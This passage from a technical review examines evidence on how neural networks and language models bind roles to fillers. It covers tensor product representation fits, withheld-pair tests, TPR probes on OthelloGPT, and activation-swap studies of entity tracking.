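McCoy and colleagues call this a strong baseline because it assumes that the letters present can still be recovered from the fit. With a purely atomic code, even that would be impossible, since the vector for C in third place is unrelated to the vectors for C in other places. Choosing three letters at random from the alphabet would succeed once in 17,576 attempts. McCoy and colleagues count a result as evidence of binding if it exceeds the baseline for some numbers of withheld pairs, and allow that noise or other factors may explain why it does not for others.

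### Results for letter networks

McCoy and colleagues ran the test on all four architectures and the three order-sensitive tasks, with ten runs for each combination. They used the withheld pairs with B and E to adjust the fitting procedure and those with A, C, D and F for the final test, so each test list had at most four withheld pairs.

In eleven of the twelve combinations, average accuracy was well above the baseline for the larger numbers of withheld pairs. Some combinations stayed near 100% throughout, while others varied considerably between runs. MLPs, GRUs and bottleneck Transformers have to hold the whole list in one vector, and for them these results are good evidence that the letter codes are related across places.

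The exception was the standard Transformer that interleaves letters. Its failure is puzzling because the fit scored 1.0 on lists with the withheld pairs for B and E. A fit's success on new pairs can evidently depend on which pairs the researcher withholds. The penalty described below might have helped on the other letters, but the selection procedure did not apply it to this fit because the score on B and E was already perfect.

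The good results for Transformers that copy or reverse their input are weaker evidence of binding than the other successes, because the single-letter vectors in these models could be sums of a letter vector and a position vector. The 1/n! baseline rules out atomic codes but not this additive code.

### A penalty that discourages lookup tables

A researcher could prevent lookup tables by making the filler and role vectors short, but vectors that are too short would also miss real structure. McCoy and colleagues instead kept the long vectors and added a penalty, so that training minimises

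mean squared error + λ L₂,₁(F) + λ L₂,₁(R)

Here F and R are matrices whose columns are the filler and role vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Row i of F contains the i-th entry of every filler vector. The L₂,₁ norm is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows.

Suppose two fillers have the vectors (3, 0) and (4, 0). The rows of F are then (3, 4) and (0, 0), and the L₂,₁ penalty is 5 + 0 = 5. If the vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 4) instead, the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. The plain sum of squares is 25 in both cases. The L₂,₁ penalty is lower when fillers share an entry and leave another unused, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each filler.

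The penalty doesn't cover W, so it doesn't strictly rule out a lookup table. Its effect depends on how training proceeds, and McCoy and colleagues had to find a suitable λ by trial and error. They chose the value that worked best on one set of withheld pairs and ran the final test on a different set. The table gives accuracies on the pairs used to choose λ. In the language-model rows, a newly trained decoder reads the vector of the full stop after a list of nouns.

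| Network | Task | Withheld pairs | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Copying | 2 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GRU | Interleaving | 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck Transformer | Interleaving | 2 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 | Noun list | 5 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 | Noun list | 5 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 2 | Noun list | 5 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS | Arithmetic | 2 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS | Syllogisms | 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
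| GPT-OSS | Running code | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The fits for MLPs, standard Transformers and reversing GRUs scored 1.0 without the penalty, as did the fits for GPT-OSS on three tasks that change the grammar of a sentence.

The size of the filler vectors explains much of the difference between letters and noun lists. At least 24 of the 26 letters were familiar in every role, and their filler vectors had only 20 entries, so the fit had enough examples to learn how each role transforms them. In the noun lists, 280 of the 300 nouns were familiar in each place, but the filler vectors had 300 entries. Without the penalty, each noun could have its own entry, and nothing pushed the fit to relate a new pair to familiar ones.

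### Results for language models

The final tests on language models covered five-noun lists and two-clause sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker helped the captain". McCoy and colleagues withheld ten nouns for the test at each noun position in the lists and sentences. Accuracy at the middle layer was well above the baseline for all seven models, but at the first layer it was sometimes at or below the baseline.

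These are the most persuasive results for large models, because a single vector holds several nouns and their order, which a simple sum of word and position vectors could not do. McCoy and colleagues also took λ from the noun lists and never adjusted it for sentences, so they could not have tuned it to make the sentence test succeed.

They also tested GPT-OSS on arithmetic, syllogisms, code and the three grammar tasks, this time by feeding the fitted vectors back into the model. Accuracy was well above the baseline in every task except arithmetic when larger numbers of pairs were withheld.

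In GPT-OSS, however, each word has its own vector, so the additive explanation for standard Transformers also applies. McCoy and colleagues found that they could usually replace a word by editing its vector alone, which suggests that the model stores a word's identity mainly there. The model might then handle a new word in a familiar position without multiplicative binding. The six successes and failures are better evidence against a purely atomic code than for an outer product or any similar operation.

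Arithmetic failed by a clear margin. Even with the best penalty, accuracy on two withheld numbers was 0.43, below the 0.5 baseline. Guessing should do slightly better than 0.5, because swapping the two factors of a product doesn't change the answer.

But this failure doesn't show that GPT-OSS has an atomic code for numbers. McCoy and colleagues withheld 1, 2 and 3 from the first number in the expression, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third, leaving only seven familiar digits in each place. If the model's digit vectors use more than seven independent entries, seven examples may not be enough to determine how a place transforms the three withheld digits, even if the model binds digits to places by a general rule. The vectors may also contain partial results, such as a product, which are not sums of separate contributions from each number. Withholding one digit per place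 instead of three would help distinguish these explanations.

### Same familiar data, different predictions

The fits to noun lists are a practical case of non-identifiability. In their main experiments, McCoy and colleagues used no penalty, and their fits worked about as well as the language models' own vectors. When they withheld some pairs from training, fits of the same kind scored 0.00 on lists made entirely of new pairs. The training lists had not determined how a fit should handle lists of new pairs, and training without the penalty produced fits that failed on them.

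A researcher who tried only fits without the penalty might have concluded that Llama 3.1 has an atomic pair code. The score of 0.90 with the penalty rules this out, at least for a code with no relations between pairs. The penalty contains no information about any particular noun, so it cannot supply the correct vector for "pepper" in fourth place. It can only lead the fit to use regularities already in the network's vectors, so no choice of λ would help if the pair vectors were unrelated.

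Choosing λ on other withheld pairs does not invalidate the test, because one number cannot hold enough information to specify the vectors for dozens of new pairs. It does narrow the claim. The test shows that a fit which predicts new pairs exists and that a researcher can find it using some withheld data, but not that an ordinary close fit has found the same regularities. The fitted vectors from the main experiments on noun lists may well be lookup tables, even though the language models' own codes are not.

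A failed prediction is correspondingly weak evidence. The failure may result from an atomic code, too few familiar fillers, a poorly chosen penalty or noise. Running the same fits on a hand-built TPR with the same number of fillers, roles and withheld pairs would show whether the test could have succeeded. McCoy and colleagues did this for letters but not for arithmetic.

### Binding without a known role scheme or use

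Success in predicting new pairs supports binding to some kind of position but does not show which kind. McCoy and colleagues fitted only bidirectional roles to the letter networks in this test, and bidirectional roles that imitate left-to-right ones would also extend to new pairs. For the language models, they used fixed templates, in which grammatical and linear positions coincide.

It also leaves open whether a network uses the regularity. A decoder could respond correctly to C in third place without relying on that pair's resemblance to C in other places. It might have learned to read each pair separately, since McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from DISCOVER, and the networks' own training data may have included them.

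McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a separate vector for each word. These vectors show regular relations. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training could not have moved its vector to the right place. McCoy and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why networks with compositional vectors often handle new combinations badly. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, for instance, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. Withholding the same role-filler pairs from both the network's training and the fit would show whether the network can produce and decode a regular vector for a new pair.

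## Sentence vectors in language models: good fits without evidence of use

The withheld-pair tests on noun lists and two-clause sentences are part of a larger study in which McCoy and colleagues looked for TPRs in language models. In a recurrent network that reverses lists, the vector to fit is obvious, because the decoder receives nothing else. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at every layer. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop. These models process text from left to right, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can encode the whole sentence. Earlier researchers had also reconstructed much of a text from the vectors of its punctuation marks.

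### Three kinds of text and a new decoder

The study covers seven models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. Their vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 entries. McCoy and colleagues fitted five layers of each model, from the first to the last, on three kinds of text.

| Text | Example | Structured role schemes | Decoder's accuracy on real vectors |
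|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | Bidirectional, predecessor | Mostly above 85% |
| Simple sentences | The spy helped the poet. | Subject-verb-object | 100% |
| Complex sentences | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | Bidirectional, syntactic | Mostly above 50% |

Language models have no component that turns the vector at the full stop back into the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained a six-layer Transformer decoder to write out the preceding list or sentence from that vector alone. A single wrong word counts as a failure, so even 50% accuracy on complex sentences means that the vectors preserve a good deal of information.

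They trained the fits separately, to approximate the real vectors, and then gave the fitted vectors to the decoder. Substitution accuracy in this study therefore measures the new decoder's output, not the language model's.

Before either step, they rescaled every entry of the vectors to have the same average and spread. A few entries in language models' vectors take very large values but have little effect on behaviour, and without rescaling they could dominate the fit's error. Rescaling is an affine map, so it doesn't change which codes a fit can reproduce, but it does change how much an error in each entry counts during training. The entries may not all be equally important to how the language model works.

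### Word order beats grammar

For simple sentences, the subject-verb-object scheme scored 100%, but the fixed template makes it equivalent to a scheme based on word order. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. The *predecessor* scheme, in which a word's role is the word before it, did much worse, although it has 301 roles to the bidirectional scheme's 12. This comparison is uneven because, if the three list lengths are equally common, the training data contain each noun in each bidirectional role about 110 times but each ordered pair of nouns only about three times.

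The complex sentences provide a better comparison. A word's *syntactic* role is its grammatical path to the main verb. In the table's example, "polite" modifies the subject of the main verb. Neither this scheme nor the bidirectional one can reproduce the other's roles. "Runner" is the subject in both "the runner avoided" and "the polite runner avoided", but it is the second word in one and the third in the other. The second word is a noun in the first phrase and an adjective in the second.

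Bidirectional roles fitted substantially better, which surprised McCoy and colleagues because many earlier studies had found grammatical information in language models. They suspected that the result was due to their decoder, which they had trained to write out words in order. So they trained two more sets of decoders to produce grammatical analyses of the sentence, one with nested brackets around phrases and one with links between words. They gave these decoders the same fitted vectors as before, and bidirectional roles still did best.

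McCoy and colleagues conclude that vectors at the full stop mainly record word order, and that the new decoders may have learned to parse the sentence themselves. The evidence supports this, at least when word order is compared with the syntactic scheme they wrote. It doesn't show that the models record each word's position from both ends. They did not try left-to-right or right-to-left roles on these sentences, so position counted back from the full stop might be enough.

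### What a new decoder can and cannot show

If a decoder can learn to parse, its output reflects its own training as well as the vector's contents. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that these experiments do not show whether the language models use the structure, because the fits reproduced the behaviour of a newly trained decoder.

One reason to take this limitation seriously is that a language model rarely needs the vector at the full stop to get a sentence's content. Its attention mechanism gives later tokens direct access to the vectors of the sentence's words. The vector at the full stop may contain a copy of that content that the model seldom uses.

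The second reason concerns the last layer, where the model uses a vector only to predict the next token and can't access it when processing later tokens. Yet the new decoders recovered every simple sentence from the last layer as well as from the earlier ones. Predicting the word after "The spy helped the poet." may depend on the topic and perhaps on who did what, but it can hardly require a complete record of the sentence. Some of what a decoder recovers from these vectors is probably left over from earlier layers.

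The fits therefore show that the sentence can be read out and that a sum of word-position contributions describes the readable part well.

### Fitted vectors that decode better than real ones

On complex sentences, the decoders often did much better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 0.71 with the real vectors and 0.96 with the bidirectional fit, even though the decoder had trained only on real vectors.

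McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a symbolic structure that the language model realises imperfectly. On their account, the decoder learns to rely on the structure and makes mistakes when the real vectors deviate from it. The fitted vectors reproduce the structure without the deviations, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes with them. They argue that the structure must be present in the real vectors in some sense, or the decoder would not have learned to depend on it. They also take the result as support for *limitivism*, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice.

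A less interesting explanation is that the fit starts from the true sentence, not from the language model's vector. The researcher supplies every word and its position, so the fit restores any word that the model's vector has lost.

Suppose, for example, that one entry of the vector averages 1 in sentences with "spy" as the subject and −1 in sentences with "poet", but the combination of other words moves it up or down by as much as 1.5. A decoder that checks the sign will usually be right. In a "spy" sentence where the other words lower the entry by 1.5, the entry is −0.5, and the decoder outputs "poet". The fit has learned the averages, so when given "spy" as the subject it produces 1, and the decoder outputs "spy", even though nobody could have recovered "spy" from the original −0.5.

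Small losses of this kind would be enough to explain the gap. The example in the table has eight words other than "the". If a decoder got each of them right 96% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would reproduce the whole sentence about 72% of the time.

Both explanations assume that the pair vectors are readable on average and that something in the individual vector interferes, but they differ on what the 0.96 measures. On the second explanation, the 0.96 doesn't measure how much of a sentence the language model's vector contains, and the improvement would also occur with an atomic pair code, so it isn't evidence for symbols in particular. McCoy and colleagues warn about excess structure in a fit, but they don't apply that warning to the 0.96.

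A language model computes the same vector whenever it reads the same sentence, so the interference, the part of the vector that the fit misses, is not random noise. It also depends on the words, but in a way that a sum over positions does not capture. It might be useless to the model, or it might represent what the words mean together.

One experiment would separate the explanations fairly directly. A researcher could search for the sentence whose fitted vector lies closest to the real vector, and give the decoder that fitted vector instead of the one for the true sentence. The selected vector would depend only on the real vector, so it could not contain anything that the real vector had lost. If accuracy rose from 0.71 towards 0.96, the real vector contained the information and the decoder had read it badly. If accuracy stayed near 0.71 despite a thorough search, the advantage probably came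 from fitting with the true sentence. Training a larger decoder on more real vectors would also help, but only if accuracy rose, because the decoder could still be the cause of a failure.

Limitivism needs a different test. If models approach a symbol system as they grow or train for longer, the gap between real and fitted vectors should shrink. McCoy and colleagues don't specify which limit matters, and comparing the gap across model sizes or stages of training would make the idea more specific.

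### Editing the vector at the full stop

McCoy and colleagues also performed constituent surgery on these vectors, replacing one noun at a time. They trained new decoders and new fits for the fixed five-noun and two-clause templates. In every model, the decoder's accuracy on edited vectors was close to its accuracy on unedited ones.

These edits add to the evidence from the fits. The 0.96 came from vectors containing only what the fit captures, whereas an edited vector, as on SCAN, also keeps the remainder, the part of the original sentence's vector that the fit misses. The decoder still usually gave the right answer, and the wrong sentence's remainder did little more harm than the right one's. This suggests that the remainder affects the decoder much like noise. The inference is tentative, because changing one noun may hardly alter the remainder, and the fixed templates are easier than the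 complex sentences that produced the large gap.

The edits don't add evidence that the language model uses the vector, because the edited vector again goes to the new decoder. A researcher could instead put it back into the language model and ask "Who helped the poet?", while preventing later tokens from attending to the words of the sentence. If the answer changed to match the edit, that would show that the model can use the vector at the full stop. Repeating the test without blocking attention would show whether it normally does.

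### Four methods built from one fit

Zhang and McCoy use similar fits to argue more broadly that TPRs explain why several popular methods for studying language models work. Their sentences all have the form "the doctor will see the lawyer". They fitted the final vector at the full stop in three language models, and the sentence vectors of three embedding models, which are trained to represent a whole text as a single vector.

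| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because nobody trained their full-stop vectors to summarise sentences. The sentences differ only in subject, verb and object, and the fits could store a separate vector for each of the 159 word-role pairs, so they could have reproduced any code that adds up one vector per pair. The missing 26% to 36% must therefore depend on combinations of words, unless training left the fits short of their best. Incomplete training may explain some of it, since a second set of fits to the embedding models, with the same settings but fewer sentences, reached between 0.96 and 0.99.

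Zhang and McCoy then use the fits to construct analogies, as they did for number sequences, and three other tools that researchers normally obtain in other ways. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one feature, such as the subject, from a vector. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Activation patching* replaces a vector in one run of a model with the corresponding vector from another run to see how the output changes.

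The constructed analogies again did at least as well as the usual ones. The table compares some of the probes and autoencoders.

| Tool | Measure | Trained in the usual way | Constructed from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject probe, ModernBERT | Accuracy | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Subject probe, EmbeddingGemma | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100% |
| Autoencoder, OLMo 2 | R² | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Autoencoder, GPT-OSS | R² | 0.990 | 0.985 |

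The constructed probes also reproduce some of the trained probes' failures. For a GRU that reverses six-symbol sequences, a trained probe identified the first symbol 59% of the time and the last symbol every time. The constructed probes scored 57% and 100%.

### Which successes need binding?

Zhang and McCoy illustrate analogies with four sentences:

the doctor will see the patient − the doctor will help the student + the lawyer will help the student = the lawyer will see the patient

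Such analogies also hold for an atomic pair code, as an example with unrelated vectors shows. Let the doctor as subject be (5, 1) and the lawyer as subject (0, 2). Let "see" be (3, 3) and "help" (1, 7). Let the patient as object be (2, 0) and the student as object (4, 6).

| Sentence | Sum |
|---|---|
| the doctor will see the patient | (10, 4) |
| the doctor will help the student | (10, 14) |
| the lawyer will help the student | (5, 15) |
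| the lawyer will see the patient | (5, 5) |

The first vector minus the second plus the third is (10 − 10 + 5, 4 − 14 + 15) = (5, 5), which is exactly the fourth sentence's vector. Only an analogy that crosses roles would require binding, such as one that uses the difference between doctor and lawyer as subjects to predict their difference as objects.

Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles may draw on shared representations of the words, because every constructed probe uses the same filler vectors. But if the fit is a lookup table, the shared filler vector for "doctor" is only a label. The constructed probe for subjects only has to tell the subject vectors apart, which it can do if the pair vectors are independent enough.

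The autoencoders depend on binding even less, because they have one feature for each word-role pair, which makes their features an atomic pair code by design. Their high R² is also weak evidence about the fit. An autoencoder receives the real vector and can adjust 159 continuous features to reproduce it, whereas the fit receives only the three words. This is probably why an autoencoder constructed from the OLMo 2 fit reached an R² of 0.982 when the fit itself reached 0.64.

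Patching is the most informative of the four, because the output comes from the language model. Zhang and McCoy gave each model a prompt such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which it should complete with "actor". Patching in a vector from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" can change the answer to "linguist". They then patched in a vector calculated from the fit instead, and compared its effect with the original vector's at every layer and token. For OLMo 2, the correlation between the two was 0.9998.

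The models' answers therefore depend on the differences that the fits predict. But the edit only exchanges one subject for another, so it requires the difference between two pair vectors but no relation between roles. The results also give little support to the idea that models use sentence information stored at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy report that the position where the edit is effective moves from the subject noun in early layers to the last token of the prompt in late ones. However, patching one token at a time could miss a copy of the information at the full stop if the model also had a copy elsewhere.

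Only their withheld-pair test checks more than additivity. When they excluded some nouns as subjects and others as objects, the fits to embedding models had an average R² of 0.95 on sentences with the missing pairs, compared with 0.97 on familiar ones. This rules out entirely unrelated pair vectors. But the result may not require much binding of nouns to roles, because an embedding model could give "the chef will see the doctor" and "the doctor will see the chef" almost the same vector. A fit could then predict most of the contribution of "doctor" as a subject from its contribution as an object. Reporting the R² of a bag-of-words fit would show how much of the 0.95 depends on roles.

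### Probes that assume a tensor product

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) apply their *TPR probe* to OthelloGPT, a small Transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The probe reads roles and fillers out of a vector, whereas DISCOVER builds a vector from known roles and fillers. Earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the whole board from OthelloGPT's activations, with a separate direction for each of the 64 squares in each of three states: empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's piece.

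In the TPR probe, squares are roles and the three states are fillers. A learned linear map M turns the activation h into a matrix B = M(h), and the probe scores each combination as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s is the vector for square s and f_c is the vector for state c. When each square vector has 64 entries, the probe can give every square its own row of B. Lee and colleagues show that the probe then only rewrites the 192 linear directions. They also note that the probe's factors are not unique, because M can compensate for changes to them.

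Lee and colleagues therefore concentrate on a probe with 52 entries per square and two per state. It has 58% of the linear probes' parameters and still classifies 99% of squares correctly. When the linear probes are compressed to the same number of parameters by truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, they classify only 85% correctly. Lee and colleagues infer that the TPR probe has captured structure beyond a simple reduction in dimensions. But the compressed linear probes had only 80 dimensions, while the TPR probe could use 52 × 2 = 104. The TPR probe was also trained for accuracy under its constraint, whereas the linear probes were compressed after training. A comparison with a linear probe trained with 104 dimensions would be fairer.

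The TPR probe's 99% on OthelloGPT's activations is little evidence of binding, because the probe also reached 99% in one of their controls. In that control, they replaced the activations with an atomic pair code, which sums random vectors, one for each combination of square and state.

Lee and colleagues measured how well the distance between two squares on the board, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their square vectors. The R² was 0.54 for OthelloGPT and 0.24 for the random code. The exact similarities depend on which of many equivalent solutions training finds, but the same procedure produced both numbers, so the difference probably comes from the activations. This suggests that OthelloGPT encodes neighbouring squares in related ways, which counts against an atomic code with completely unrelated vectors. It doesn't show that a piece has the same filler vector on every square.

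Their edits also give no reason to prefer the factorised description to the list of directions. Changing a square through either the TPR probe or the ordinary linear probes altered OthelloGPT's predicted moves almost perfectly. Unlike the edits at the full stop, these do show that the model uses the edited information, but Lee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that OthelloGPT represents the board as a TPR.

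Binding is also hard to detect in Othello because the game has so few fillers. The probe's choice among three states depends only on the differences between their scores, which two numbers can specify. Filler vectors with two entries can therefore fit any three unrelated vectors on a given square, and the only real constraint is that 64 squares must fit into 52 entries. In a game with a dozen kinds of piece, such as chess, a probe could use filler vectors with far fewer entries than there are kinds of piece, and it would then have much more difficulty fitting a random code.

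## Entity tracking: rival accounts of how language models bind

Other research groups study binding in language models without fitting TPRs. They give a model a short text that pairs people or boxes with things, ask it which goes with which, and edit its activations to see how it finds the answer. Because the edited vectors stay inside the language model, the results concern what the model uses rather than what a new decoder can read. One account, based on a single kind of role, passed tests on short lists but failed on longer ones.

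### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where Bob lives. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same label and answers by finding the country whose label matches Bob's. The label is a *binding vector*, which the model adds to the vector for the word:

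activation = f(France) + b(first pair)

People and countries have separate binding vectors. Nobody can measure b on its own, because subtracting a constant from b and adding it to f leaves their sum unchanged. The same is true of the pair vectors and the bias in a TPR fit. But Feng and Steinhardt could measure the difference between the binding vectors for first-listed and second-listed countries. They averaged the activations of many countries in each position and subtracted one average from the other.

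In the swap experiment, they added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still answered according to the original text.

| Labels swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
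| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because two edits that each reverse the answers cancel out, which would be unlikely if they merely damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The labels also transferred between tasks. On texts with three pairs, label differences from a task about fruits gave an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for label differences from the task itself and 0.33 for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

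A binding vector is a role vector that the model adds to the filler. Adding the two works because each token holds a single item, as with a letter vector plus a position vector. The swap experiment is therefore not evidence that the model uses an outer product.

It also leaves open what the labels record. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the position information that attention uses for the two people's activations, and the answers hardly changed. So the model doesn't rely on an activation's position when it answers. But the model had computed the activations before the swap, so their labels could still record which pair came first.

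### A direction for order

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found evidence that order matters. The texts described seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The researchers collected the activations for the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations were arranged along one direction from the first box to the last.

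They then moved the first box's activation along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the first step changed the answer from the coffee to the stone, and the second changed it to the map. The answer was still the map after the third step and skipped to the fifth object after the fourth, so each box occupies a range on a continuous scale.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order. It does not simply record token position, because the values along it hardly changed when filler words at the start of the text pushed every later token back. It does not record the relation between object and box either, because the values of objects and boxes still matched almost as closely after Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that no object was in any box.

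These edits show that order can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on order, because Dai and colleagues chose how strongly to shift the activation.

### Inputs on which three accounts disagree

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this positional account against two rivals. The example is a list of people and what they love, ending with "Tim loves tea".

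- Under the *positional* mechanism, the model works out that the question is about the fourth group and takes its answer from the fourth group.
- Under the *lexical* mechanism, the model looks for the item paired with the name "Tim".
- Under the *reflexive* mechanism, the model follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a language model reads from left to right. The activation for "tea" can include Tim's name, but the activation for "Tim" cannot include "tea", so the model can't use the lexical mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?". Instead, the activation for "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model retrieves when the question mentions tea.

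For an ordinary question, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of inputs like this one:

| Group | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on both inputs and copied the last token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The copied vector holds whatever the model uses to find Ann's item in the counterfactual list, which the model then applies to the original list. If the vector specifies the second group, the answer is "jam". If it specifies Ann, the answer is "ale", and if it points to "pie", the answer is "pie". If the edit has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

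The model could also have answered "pie" because it had already retrieved that answer before the copy. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactual answers that were missing from the original list, such as "cod". The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the usual layer the vector contains a pointer rather than the answer itself, and that pointer has no match in the original list.

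### How the mixture changes

The study covered ten tasks and nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine models on two of the tasks, and two of the models on all ten. Most lists had 20 groups.

No single mechanism explained the results. The positional mechanism dominated when it pointed to the first or last groups, but in the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism specified, so the model's positional information seems to be approximate.

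In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms dominated. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it asked for the last, as the left-to-right argument predicts.

To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler causal model under the same interventions. Their model gives the item in group i the score

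score(i) = w_pos N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) [i = l] + w_ref(r) [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. The weights and the width are fitted.

The table compares the predicted answer probabilities with those of Gemma 2 2B on lists of musicians, genres and instruments. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

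| Mechanisms in the model | First item asked for | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (all groups equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

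Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full mixture, which averages 0.95, and the exact positional account, which averages 0.44. This contrast overstates the mixture's advantage a little, because an account that puts all its probability on one group scores badly whenever the model is uncertain. The bell-curve version is a fairer comparison, and its average of about 0.76 is still well below the mixture's.

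The 0.95 describes average behaviour, since each distribution is a mean over 150 edits. It also comes from cases where the signals conflict, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer they shared. The proportions therefore show which signal determines the answer when the signals disagree, and ordinary questions may draw on all three at once.

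### Why short lists hid the problem

The early swap experiments used lists of two pairs, one first and one last. The positional mechanism works best in those two positions, so the experiments could not have revealed its weakness in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every length from 3 to 20 groups on two models and found that the mechanism became steadily less effective in the middle as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the longest made little difference, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words.

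Much longer padding, of up to 500 tokens between groups, weakened the lexical mechanism. The positional mechanism gained some influence but became even less precise, especially in the first half of the list.

Researchers still use the short test. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes swapping average label vectors in texts with two pairs. Its test questions use names that were not used to estimate the labels, so a successful swap can't depend on memorised names. But with only two pairs, the test can't show whether the labels would still work in the middle of a longer list.

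### The mixture depends on the model

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the counterfactual test on 22 models and 29 versions of the tasks. Thirteen of the models use rotary position embeddings, a standard way to give attention information about token positions, in the same form at every layer. The other nine are hybrids that vary or omit this information at some layers. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all thirteen non-hybrid models and in none of the hybrids. Its share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B.

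These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared small models with identical training settings. In the hybrid model, half of the layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the layers that attend to the whole text receive no explicit position information.

| Measure | Standard | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the positional mechanism | 17.6% | 10.0% |
| Answers from the lexical mechanism | 56.6% | 68.6% |
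| Accuracy of a linear probe for order | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Finding one key among similar keys | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| Returning all values for a key | 35.0% | 80.8% |

A third model, which limited the attention range of half its layers but kept position information in every layer, showed no such shift away from position. The last two rows involve no edits to activations, so they suggest that the mechanisms also matter for ordinary behaviour, although other effects of the design could contribute.

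Results for a single model may also depend on the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar blurring across neighbouring boxes in Gemma models when the text describes removing an object from a box. The blurring largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to read. In heads that find the right box, the study identified separate sets of directions for order and for the object's identity. Editing either set moved some of the attention to another box, and editing both moved most of it, so a single head can use both kinds of information. The method left part of the attention score unexplained, and it finds only features that the researcher has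 defined in advance.

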